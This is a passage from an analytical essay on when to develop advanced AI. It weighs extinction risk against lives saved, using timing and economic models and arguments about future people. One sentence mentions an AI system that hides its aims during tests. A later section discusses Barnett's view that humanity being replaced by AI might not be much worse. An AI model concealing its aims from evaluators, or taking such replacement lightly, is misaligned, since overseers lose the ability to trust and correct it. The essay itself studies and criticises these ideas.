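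The possibility that a pause never ends matters a great deal if AI would end all deaths. Suppose that a one-year pause lowers the extinction risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Launching now saves 90 per cent of the people alive, and launching after the pause saves about 94.3 per cent. If the chance that the pause never ends is more than 4.5 per cent, pausing saves fewer people in expectation than launching now. This is the strongest form of wolajacy's worry that if AI is not launched now, it may never be.

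The worry that a pause might become permanent almost disappears if AI's benefits are more modest. If AI would postpone 186 million deaths and carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, launching it now saves 167 million expected lives and loses 830 million. Even a pause that was certain to become permanent would therefore save lives on balance compared with launching now. Only someone who expects AI to save a large share of humanity, or who thinks the risk is small, has reason to fear a permanent pause more than an immediate launch.

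A pause is also less likely to last forever if the conditions for ending it are set in advance. One reader of the post thought a pause without such conditions would have no chance of success. Bostrom's formula suggests launching when the risk falls below a fixed level. That level can't be postponed as a calendar date can, but regulators would still have to agree on how to measure the risk, and Bostrom warns that sensible criteria could be hard to specify.

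Grace considers the harm from stopping too much minuscule compared with the harm from stopping too little, and the basic timing model partly supports this. In the example with a 50 per cent risk, launching immediately loses 74 years of life expectancy compared with launching on the best date, while waiting twice as long as the best delay loses 41. Launching too early is the worse mistake in this case, but a loss of 41 years is not minuscule compared with 74. If the starting risk is only 1 per cent, an immediate launch is best and an 8.8-year delay loses 262 years of life expectancy. The real loss from a delay that long would be smaller, because the model exaggerates how many people die in the first years of waiting.

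## What economic models say about how much risk to accept

Bostrom's timing model measures success mainly in years of life. If AI also made people much richer, they might accept more risk for it, and economists have tools for weighing wealth against the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting for much faster growth. In a 2025 paper, he asks how much to spend on lowering that chance. Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, but he wrote both papers before the move, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

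### Trading risk for growth

Jones imagines a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI in order to maximise everyone's expected well-being. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a risk δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that growth ends when the planner switches the AI off.

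The well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c in a year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With γ = 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all, with death counting as zero.

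Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

u(c)/(u′(c)c) < g/δ,

where u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it from American data. A statistical life worth $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. The right side is the growth that AI brings for each unit of risk. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk, it equals 10. Since 6 is less than 10, the planner switches the AI on, and switches it off once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

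With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 only when log c has risen by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the cumulative risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a cumulative risk of 4 per cent. With γ = 3, the cumulative risk is 2 per cent.

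If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5 and the planner never switches the AI on, for all three values of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the choice between using the AI for 40 years and never using it depends on an unmeasured number.

How much risk to accept also depends on how rich people already are. With γ = 2 and a 2 per cent yearly risk, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want to run the AI for about five years, at a cumulative risk of 10 per cent, while the average American should refuse. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, and in this model a year of their lives is worth fewer years of consumption.

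Even when the planner runs the AI, the benefits are far less than a hundred times the harms. In the example with a 1 per cent risk, the first year of running the AI permanently raises consumption by about 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. The benefit-to-harm ratio R is therefore 10/6, or about 1.7, and it falls as people get richer. For the first year's R to reach 100, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 6,000.

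### Why riches alone justify little risk

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, well-being at consumption c is 7 − 1/c, so people today are at 6 and people with infinite wealth would be at 7. To raise well-being from 6 to 7, a planner should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of it falling to zero. In a richer version of the model, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year even without AI, so people would get part of that gain anyway. The highest acceptable risk, even for immediate infinite wealth, then falls to one in fourteen, or about 7 per cent. With γ = 3, it is 2.6 per cent.

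Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites evidence for lower values of γ in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (the slides are dated 2023, evidently a slip for 2025). Studies find that when income rises by 10 per cent, the value of a statistical life rises by 5 to 10 per cent. With γ = 2, it would rise by about 22 per cent. Lashkari calculates that the evidence implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, even lower than in the logarithmic case.

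With such a γ in Jones's first model, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, falls as people get richer and never reaches 10. The planner therefore never switches the AI off, and extinction becomes practically certain. Few people would treat this result as advice. The studies compare people at today's incomes who face small risks, so they cannot show how much a 55-fold rise in consumption would be worth. They do make it hard to claim that the data simply establish γ = 2.

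### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model includes extra years of life, which do not lose value in the same way as extra consumption. The planner now either launches the AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never launches it. A successful launch raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. It may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

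Highest extinction risk at which the benefit-to-harm ratio R, measured in well-being, reaches the value shown (R = 1 from Jones; R = 100 is own arithmetic from his results):

| Value of γ | Faster growth only, R = 1 | Faster growth only, R = 100 | Growth and half the death rate, R = 1 | Growth and half the death rate, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 0.5% | 57% | 1.3% |
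| 2 | 4.9% | 0.05% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.02% | 26.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the increase with γ = 2 or 3 comes from longer life rather than wealth. The planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year (after allowing for births), and 1 per cent of people die each year, so a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 discounted years. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is about as good as a certain 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25 per cent.

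The AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 10 per cent. If all of that risk is extinction and γ is 2, the gamble of launching AI is not worth taking if AI only makes people rich, but is worth taking if it also doubles their lifespans. The economic case for accepting such a risk therefore depends mostly on medical benefits, and so on the same uncertain forecasts about ageing as the estimates of lives saved.

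A lower discount rate strengthens both effects. For AI that brings infinite wealth but no medical gains, with γ = 2, Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. But in a simpler version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

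### A much stricter answer

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should accept hardly any risk unless utility is close to logarithmic. In one comparison, they assume that AI takes over economic decisions and either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year without lengthening anyone's life. The planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year.

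Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction (last column: own arithmetic, with a year of life worth six years of consumption today, as in Jones):

| Value of γ | Growiec and Prettner | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

(Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but their own table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

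The two columns differ so much because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive, rather than fitting their utility function to what people pay to avoid danger. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, so people would hardly ever accept even a small risk of death to save money.

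The near-zero figures are therefore a poor guide to how much risk people should accept. A limit of 8 or 16 per cent is much less strict, but many researchers estimate that the danger is higher than that.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that come later, which Jones leaves out. With γ = 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. This is nearly equivalent to a limit of 0.28 per cent, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of well-being 196 years from now counts for only 0.28 per cent as much as one today. When they model a danger that builds up as the economy grows, the planner accepts AI only if the yearly risk never rises above about 0.009 per cent.

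### Growth without AI, and pauses

Jones's first model assumes that growth stops when the planner switches the AI off, which overstates the benefit of AI. Tom Houlden (2024) removed this assumption in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He let consumption grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and spread the risk over time. The largest change is in a case with almost logarithmic utility, where the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 to 15 years and the cumulative risk falls from 31 to 14 per cent. In another case, the planner no longer runs the AI at all. The remaining cases change much less.

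Houlden then assumed AI growth of 30 per cent a year and added a six-month pause for safety work, which lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raises expected well-being, by up to 3.27 per cent, only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In his other cases, the pause slightly lowers expected well-being by delaying growth.

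People who care less about extra wealth gain less from a pause because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. Under Jones's original rule, with 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the best run is 80 years with logarithmic utility and five years with γ = 2, so there is much less risk for a pause to remove in the second case.

Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 or 20 per cent for each year of work. He first found that a pause of several years was best in a few cases and no pause was best in the others. In August 2025 he reported that his program had mistakenly searched for the best pause only near its starting point, and so had missed worthwhile pauses that the corrected program finds. The old table is still in the post, but its results of zero years shouldn't be used as evidence against pausing.

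### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A pause can also give people time to learn how dangerous a technology is, a benefit that Houlden's calculations leave out. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary, they find that delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are partly irreversible. Lashkari adds that in their approach, adoption and information about a possible disaster develop together.

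Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case full adoption saves 10 million lives a year for ten years. Otherwise, it has a hidden flaw that kills 500 million people in the first year. Adopting it everywhere at once would save 90 million lives and lose 50 million in expectation, so R is 1.8.

Now suppose that only a tenth of the world adopts it in the first year, and everyone else follows if nothing goes wrong. The slower start reduces the expected number of lives saved by about 8 million. But if the flaw exists, it kills 50 million people instead of 500 million before the others find out, so expected deaths fall from 50 million to 5 million. Gradual adoption therefore saves an expected 77 million lives on net, compared with 40 million for immediate adoption.

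The case for starting small in this example depends largely on people being unable to undo the damage after they discover the flaw. The example also assumes that a small trial does proportionately little harm and reveals the flaw. That is plausible for a faulty medical program, but not for an AI system whose first serious failure could kill everyone, or one that hides its aims during tests. With such systems, waiting helps only if researchers can learn about the danger without running them.

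### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much reducing the danger is worth. At the $10 million per statistical life that US agencies use, sparing one person a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to 5 to 6 per cent of GDP per person each year.

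That is the value of removing the whole risk, but how much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction within about ten years is 1 per cent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

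Jones also ran ten million simulations in which these inputs varied. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations.

Under the same formula and Jones's main assumptions about effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 0.24 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 would exceed this threshold if all the risk fell within ten years, but not if it were spread evenly over the century. So Jones's conclusion does not require a high estimate of the risk, but a sceptic whose estimate is below the threshold can still reject it.

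Spending 1 per cent of GDP is easier to justify than spending 15.8 per cent. It costs about $850 per American a year, or $8,500 over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth spending if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Airbags save lives for much less than $10 million each. According to Platypus Economics, Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life.

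Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount to give up. The comparison is also imprecise about what the sacrifice achieved, since 1.3 million Americans died despite it.

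Lashkari objects that Covid-19 was clearly killing people and the cost of responding to it was well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money should buy. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, and puts American spending on limiting it at about 0.6–1.2 per cent, presumably of GDP. All American investment in AI was then about 1 per cent of GDP, so Jones's lower figure would have meant spending as much on safety as on AI itself. The two kinds of spending may not be separable, because most proposals for making AI safer also affect how companies develop it.

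The most serious objection is about what to buy. Jones's simulations draw the effectiveness of spending from a wide range, but nobody knows whether the true value is in the middle of that range or close to zero. Small programmes with measurable results could narrow the range before a government committed hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### What the models take as given

In all these models, economists assume rather than estimate the probability of extinction, the growth that AI will bring and the number of years it will add to people's lives, then calculate what a planner should do. Jones uses a deliberately generous growth rate of 10 per cent, five times the American average over the past 150 years. He also warns that the inputs are linked, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten everyone. Anyone who assumes both very fast growth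 and a very small risk therefore has to explain why they would occur together.

Like Bostrom's, these models treat a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Lashkari raises the same question and lists nonlethal disasters that the models leave out, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power.

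Lashkari also asks how to decide when the probability itself is unknown. Someone who thinks that yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent are equally likely can use the average, 1.5 per cent, which in Jones's first model is low enough to run the AI for at least a short time. Someone who plans for the worse of the two risks would never switch it on, even if they agreed with the first person on all the evidence and on the value of life.

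Finally, no planner like the one in Jones's model exists. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. Competition could also push them into taking risks they would rather avoid. The company that launches first may collect much of the profit, while everyone bears the risk of extinction, so launching can be worthwhile for the company at a level of risk that Jones's planner would reject.

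## Counting people who do not yet exist

Most of the calculations so far have counted only people who are alive now. If AI killed everyone, it would also prevent the lives of all the people who would have been born later, who could vastly outnumber those alive now. Counting those lives as losses can change the ratio from a hundred to one in AI's favour to a hundred to one against it. Whether to count them is an ethical question, but their effect on the ratio also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive.

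### Two views of who counts

The best argument for the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, is that a harm needs a victim. If a couple decide not to have a child, no child misses out. The philosopher Jan Narveson held in 1973 that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new people who would be happy.

The hardest case for this view is a delayed harm. Suppose a government stores nuclear waste in cheap drums that will leak in 200 years and kill a million people. None of the victims exists yet, so on this view their deaths don't count against the drums. Widening the view to include people who will exist later hardly helps. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) points out that any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. With better drums, other people would have been born instead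 of the victims. If the victims' lives were good until the leak, the cheap drums did not make them worse off, yet almost everyone would say that choosing those drums was wrong.

The impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. The best argument for it is a comparison by Derek Parfit, which opens David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023). In it, one war kills 99 per cent of humanity and another kills everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, the second war kills only 83 million more than the first. Parfit thought it many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could have had descendants for millions of years. Someone who counts only existing people can't appeal to those descendants.

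The most common impersonal view adds up the well-being in all lives, and its hardest implication to accept is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units each, total one trillion units. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, total two trillion, so the second world counts as better. Using the average instead avoids this result, but it implies that adding a happy person to an even happier world makes that world worse.

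### Why extinction outweighs delay

Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes the total view and runs as follows:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people.
2. Their lives would be worth living.
3. Each life counts in full, however many others there are and however late it comes.
4. Delaying technology by years or decades loses a tiny fraction of this future.
5. Extinction loses nearly all of it.
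6. So lowering the risk of extinction matters far more than developing technology sooner.

For the first premise, Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. He estimates that each star could support ten billion people, which gives 10²³ people at any one time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars loses over ten trillion lives. Computers that simulate human minds could raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

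Bostrom defends the second premise by arguing that a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably also give people decent lives. The conclusion still holds if the third premise is weakened to allow some discounting of later lives, or some preference for variety over numbers, as long as a significant part of what matters still adds up across lives.

The fourth premise reverses this apparent argument for haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, ten million years is 1 per cent of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion. If only existing people count and AI would end all deaths, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, over seven million times as much.

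In 2003, however, Bostrom also wrote that people who take a person-affecting view should balance safety against speed, since fast progress might let them live to enjoy the results. He worked out that balance in his 2026 timing model.

### Future people in one column

Suppose AI is expected to save 830 million lives and has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people. The expected deaths are 8.3 million, so the benefit-to-harm ratio R is 100.

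Suppose that ten billion people would have lived in each century of the next million years, or 100 trillion in all. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 billion lives. If those lives count as harm and the benefits stay the same, R falls from 100 to about 0.008.

Far fewer people than that would reverse the result. If there are F future people for each person now alive, adding them to the harm divides R by 1 + F. A ratio of 100 falls to 1 when there are 99 future people for each living one, or about 820 billion future people. At ten billion people a century, it would take a little over 8,000 years to reach that number, which is less time than has passed since people began to farm.

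### Future people in both columns

The calculation above counts people who don't yet exist only when AI prevents their lives. It should also count them when AI makes their lives possible, for instance by stopping an engineered pandemic that would have killed everyone. Likewise, enthusiasts who credit AI with trillions of future lives have to count those trillions as lost if AI causes extinction.

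Let b be the probability that humanity dies out without AI, and p the probability that AI kills everyone. Assume that the two dangers are independent and that AI removes all the others if it goes well. Then AI rescues a future that humanity would otherwise have lost with probability b(1 − p), and destroys one that humanity would otherwise have had with probability p(1 − b). The number of future people is the same in both cases and cancels. When it is so large that the people now alive hardly affect the totals,

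R = b(1 − p)/(p(1 − b)).

Toby Ord's estimates put b at about 8 per cent over the next century, if every existential catastrophe counts as extinction. R is then about 0.8 with the AI researchers' median of 10 per cent for p, and about 23 with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. For R to reach 100, p must be below 0.09 per cent, which means AI has to be roughly a hundred times less likely to end humanity than everything else combined. If AI would remove only half of the other dangers, R is half as large.

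Someone who counts future people among both the lives saved and the lives lost needs to know whether AI makes a long future more or less likely, but not whether there will be a trillion future people or 10²³.

AI could also make the future larger. If a civilisation with AI would settle the stars and hold ten times as many people as one without it, building AI would be better than never building it at any extinction risk below 90 per cent, leaving other dangers aside. But this is only an argument against giving up AI permanently, because a safer AI built ten years later could also make it possible to settle the stars.

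Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years assumes that waiting is safe. By Ord's figures, dangers other than AI add about 0.08 percentage points of existential risk a year. If AI would end those dangers, lowering AI's own risk by one point justifies a delay of only about twelve years. On the total view, safety still matters more than speed, but developing AI sooner can sometimes reduce the overall risk.

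### Barnett's objections

Barnett has two objections to delaying AI for the sake of future people. The first is that nobody can predict effects over such long periods. Economists have plenty of data on housing policy and still disagree about what a given rule will do in twenty or thirty years. Barnett sees no reason to judge AI differently from a devastating war, which nobody would support now because somebody had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. The medical benefits of AI are fairly predictable and would go to billions of living people, so he refuses to give them up for speculative gains that would take billions of years to arrive in full. His second objection is that supporters of delay must show that it would have lasting benefits. If AI will end up in control anyway, a delay may only postpone this, and its effects may fade.

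The usual reply is that one long-term effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict. If everyone dies this century, nobody will be alive in the year 3000, and we can know this without the knowledge of incomes, tastes and technology that we would need to forecast housing in that year. The objection still has force, because a long future is lost only if humanity would otherwise have had one, and a delay helps only if it changes whether people survive. These are reasons to give the distant future less weight, but they don't justify giving it no weight.

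Counting 10²³ possible people would not make the life of anyone now alive less valuable, as a related objection implies. The eight billion people now alive would become a tiny share of the total, but a villager's life does not lose value when a city grows up nearby. However, a government that simply added up lives would sacrifice everybody now alive for a slightly better chance that the larger number will exist, and many people would reject that on grounds of rights.

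Barnett's other objection is that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist afterwards and might build a civilisation of their own and settle the stars, whereas an asteroid might leave a dead planet. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the long future would still happen, with different inhabitants. Utilitarians traditionally hold that a being's capacity for well-being matters and its species does not, so they can't assume that the lives of AI minds would be worth nothing. Barnett argues that without this assumption, the comparison no longer includes astronomical numbers of future lives, only the risks and benefits to people alive now.

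He suspects that many who make the argument really value the human species as a category, much as a nationalist may value the nation above its people. He points out that every generation dies and is replaced by another, and he is not sure that being replaced by AI would be much worse. He imagines two futures to test the intuition. In one, everybody enjoys another hundred excellent years and dies peacefully, and then sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everybody suffers for two years and dies in pain, and then a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to prefer the first, although it ends the human species. They probably would, but living people also suffer less in the first future, so the preference shows only that people care about more than the survival of the species.

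One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being. Barnett thinks this doubt rests on a confusion, since he sees no reason why brains should produce something of value that computers can't. Philosophers have not settled the question, and even a small doubt can outweigh the expected benefits of AI when the possible future population is large. In the example with 100 trillion future people, suppose an AI civilisation is expected to be worth 90 per cent as much as a human one. A 0.1 per cent risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing ten billion future lives, still twelve times the 830 million that AI is expected to save. The benefits exceed the harms only if the AI civilisation is expected to be worth more than 99 per cent as much as the human one.

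Barnett answers that an AI civilisation might just as well be better than ours. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of being worthless and a 50% chance of being twice as valuable as ours should expect no loss. He recommends suspending judgement until there is evidence.

But AI systems that caused human extinction would have killed eight billion people, which is some evidence that they might treat other minds badly too, including other AI minds. Readers of Barnett's argument have also objected that people share much of what they value with their children and grandchildren, while an AI system might pursue goals that no human would see any point in. Barnett considers this objection circular because it judges the AI civilisation by human standards. That is a fair answer for a strict utilitarian, but others can reply that they have only human standards to judge by, and that they owe something to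 the generations before and after them.

The possibility that AI minds replace people also affects whether benefits and harms are counted the same way. If AI minds count after human extinction, they also count in every other future with advanced AI, including one in which people survive alongside them. A delay that made human survival more likely would then lose a few years of AI civilisation but might add a human civilisation alongside it.

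### How long the future is likely to be

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions the arithmetic. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which he takes from Ord, every century has the same value and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

A risk of 20 per cent per century gives an expected future of four centuries after this one, and a risk of 0.1 per cent gives 999. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whatever the risk per century. At 20 per cent, it gives a one-in-five chance of saving five centuries, including this one, and at 1 per cent it gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a hundred.

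In Thorstad's model, greater danger shortens humanity's expected future, so there is less of it to save. People who warn of great danger usually take it as a reason to care more about the distant future. The effect persists even if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones. If the value of each century rises with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when the risk per century is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 when it is 20 per cent.

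In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years. But for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must stay no higher than about 2 in a million for ten million centuries, which nobody alive today can ensure.

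Thorstad also criticises estimates that assume the population will stay as large as the planet can support. The average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66, only 20–30 billion more people will ever be born. Their projection spans centuries, so Barnett's doubts about prediction apply to it too. It also doesn't include the effects of longer lives or of digital minds, which could multiply much faster than people.

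The table applies these assumptions to the example with a ratio of 100.

Effect of future people when they count only as losses from extinction (own arithmetic; the last column assumes that AI would end all deaths among people now alive):

| Assumption | People still to be born | R | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | – | 100 | 0.75 |
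| 1.66 children per woman | 20–30 billion | 22–29 | 0.16–0.22 |
| Ten billion people a century, 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 17 | 0.13 |
| Ten billion people a century, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| Ten billion people a century for a million years | 100 trillion | 0.008 | 0.00006 |

A reader who gives a future person one hundredth the weight of a living one can divide the numbers in the second column by a hundred. One trillion people then count as ten billion, and R is about 45.

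Thorstad sees one good way to argue that the stakes are still astronomical, which is to assume that humanity is in a "time of perils" after which the risk will fall and stay low. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point saves an expected 100 billion lives. If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every later century, the same reduction saves an expected 500 million. Thorstad considers the time-of-perils hypothesis poorly supported.

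His assumption of constant risk fits AI badly, however, because the arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, which people face only once. Anyone who expects safe superintelligence to protect humanity from pandemics and war also believes in a time of perils that AI will end. On that view, humanity has a long future after superintelligence, which increases both the benefit of reaching it safely and the loss from failing.

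The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, measures how quickly influence on the future fades. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work gains about 10,000 QALYs. Work against extinction, he assumes very cautiously, raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. Its benefit then lasts until something cancels it, such as a later extinction, or the rise of another civilisation that would have filled the gap anyway. If such events occur at a rate of r a year, the benefit survives for t years with probability e^(−rt). For a humanity that stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion QALYs a year, the expected gain is roughly

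(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹)/r QALYs.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1 in 80 million. If people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of lives grows roughly with the cube of time, and r need only be below about 1 in 7,400. Thorstad replies that settlers would need perhaps a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, which lowers that limit to about 1 in 69,000.

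These limits apply to a small grant, whereas a decision about AI could change the risk of extinction by whole percentage points. The fading applies in both cases. If a cancelling event happens once every 10,000 years on average, an endless future on Earth is worth only as much as 10,000 certain years. Tarsney's model can also accommodate Barnett's second objection. If an equally valuable AI civilisation replaced humanity at once, it would immediately cancel the loss.

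### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Tarsney also assigns probabilities, rather than only single values, to quantities that nobody knows. He gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that people will settle the stars, a 1-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events will then come no more than once in a million years, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star will power computers running 10²⁵ happy minds. The probability of all three together is one in a trillion, but they still make the $1 million grant against extinction about 160 billion times as good as the one for public health. The grant against extinction has only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making any difference, so nearly all of its expected value comes from an outcome with a probability of about 2 in 10²⁶.

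Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide what to do. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of securing a future for 10²³ people is worth 100 million expected lives, so a government that maximised expected lives would let 99 million people die for it. The same reasoning can support almost any policy. Someone who thinks that rushing AI raises the chance of such a future by one in a quadrillion can demand haste, someone who thinks it lowers the chance by that much can demand a ban, and no evidence could show which of them is right.

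The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is hard to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a ten-mile drive carries a risk of about 1 in 9 million. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million would never wear a seat belt on such drives, although the risk over a lifetime of driving is far from negligible. Tarsney thinks the difficulty of predicting the far future is a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one. He considers it borderline whether someone who rejects fanaticism must still give priority to preventing extinction.

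The worry is weaker for AI than for Tarsney's grant. Most published estimates of the extinction risk from AI are far above one in a million, and any worthwhile slowdown would change that risk by far more than 2 in 100 trillion. Estimates of how many people will ever live do depend on remote possibilities when they include settled galaxies and computers around every star. But someone who leaves those out and expects only 40 billion more people can still conclude that a one-year delay is worth the deaths it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.13 percentage points.

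## Why the estimates are hard to check

Nobody has a way to measure whether a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by 0.13 percentage points. The US government faced a similar problem a decade ago, when it tried to weigh the medical benefits of one line of research against a small chance that the research would kill millions of people. In that case, the closest precedent for the dispute over AI, the two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

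### The dispute over dangerous pathogens

In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. By then, about 60 per cent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus rarely passed from person to person. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research hoped that knowing the dangerous mutations would help them predict the next pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for such research and ordered an assessment of the risks and benefits.

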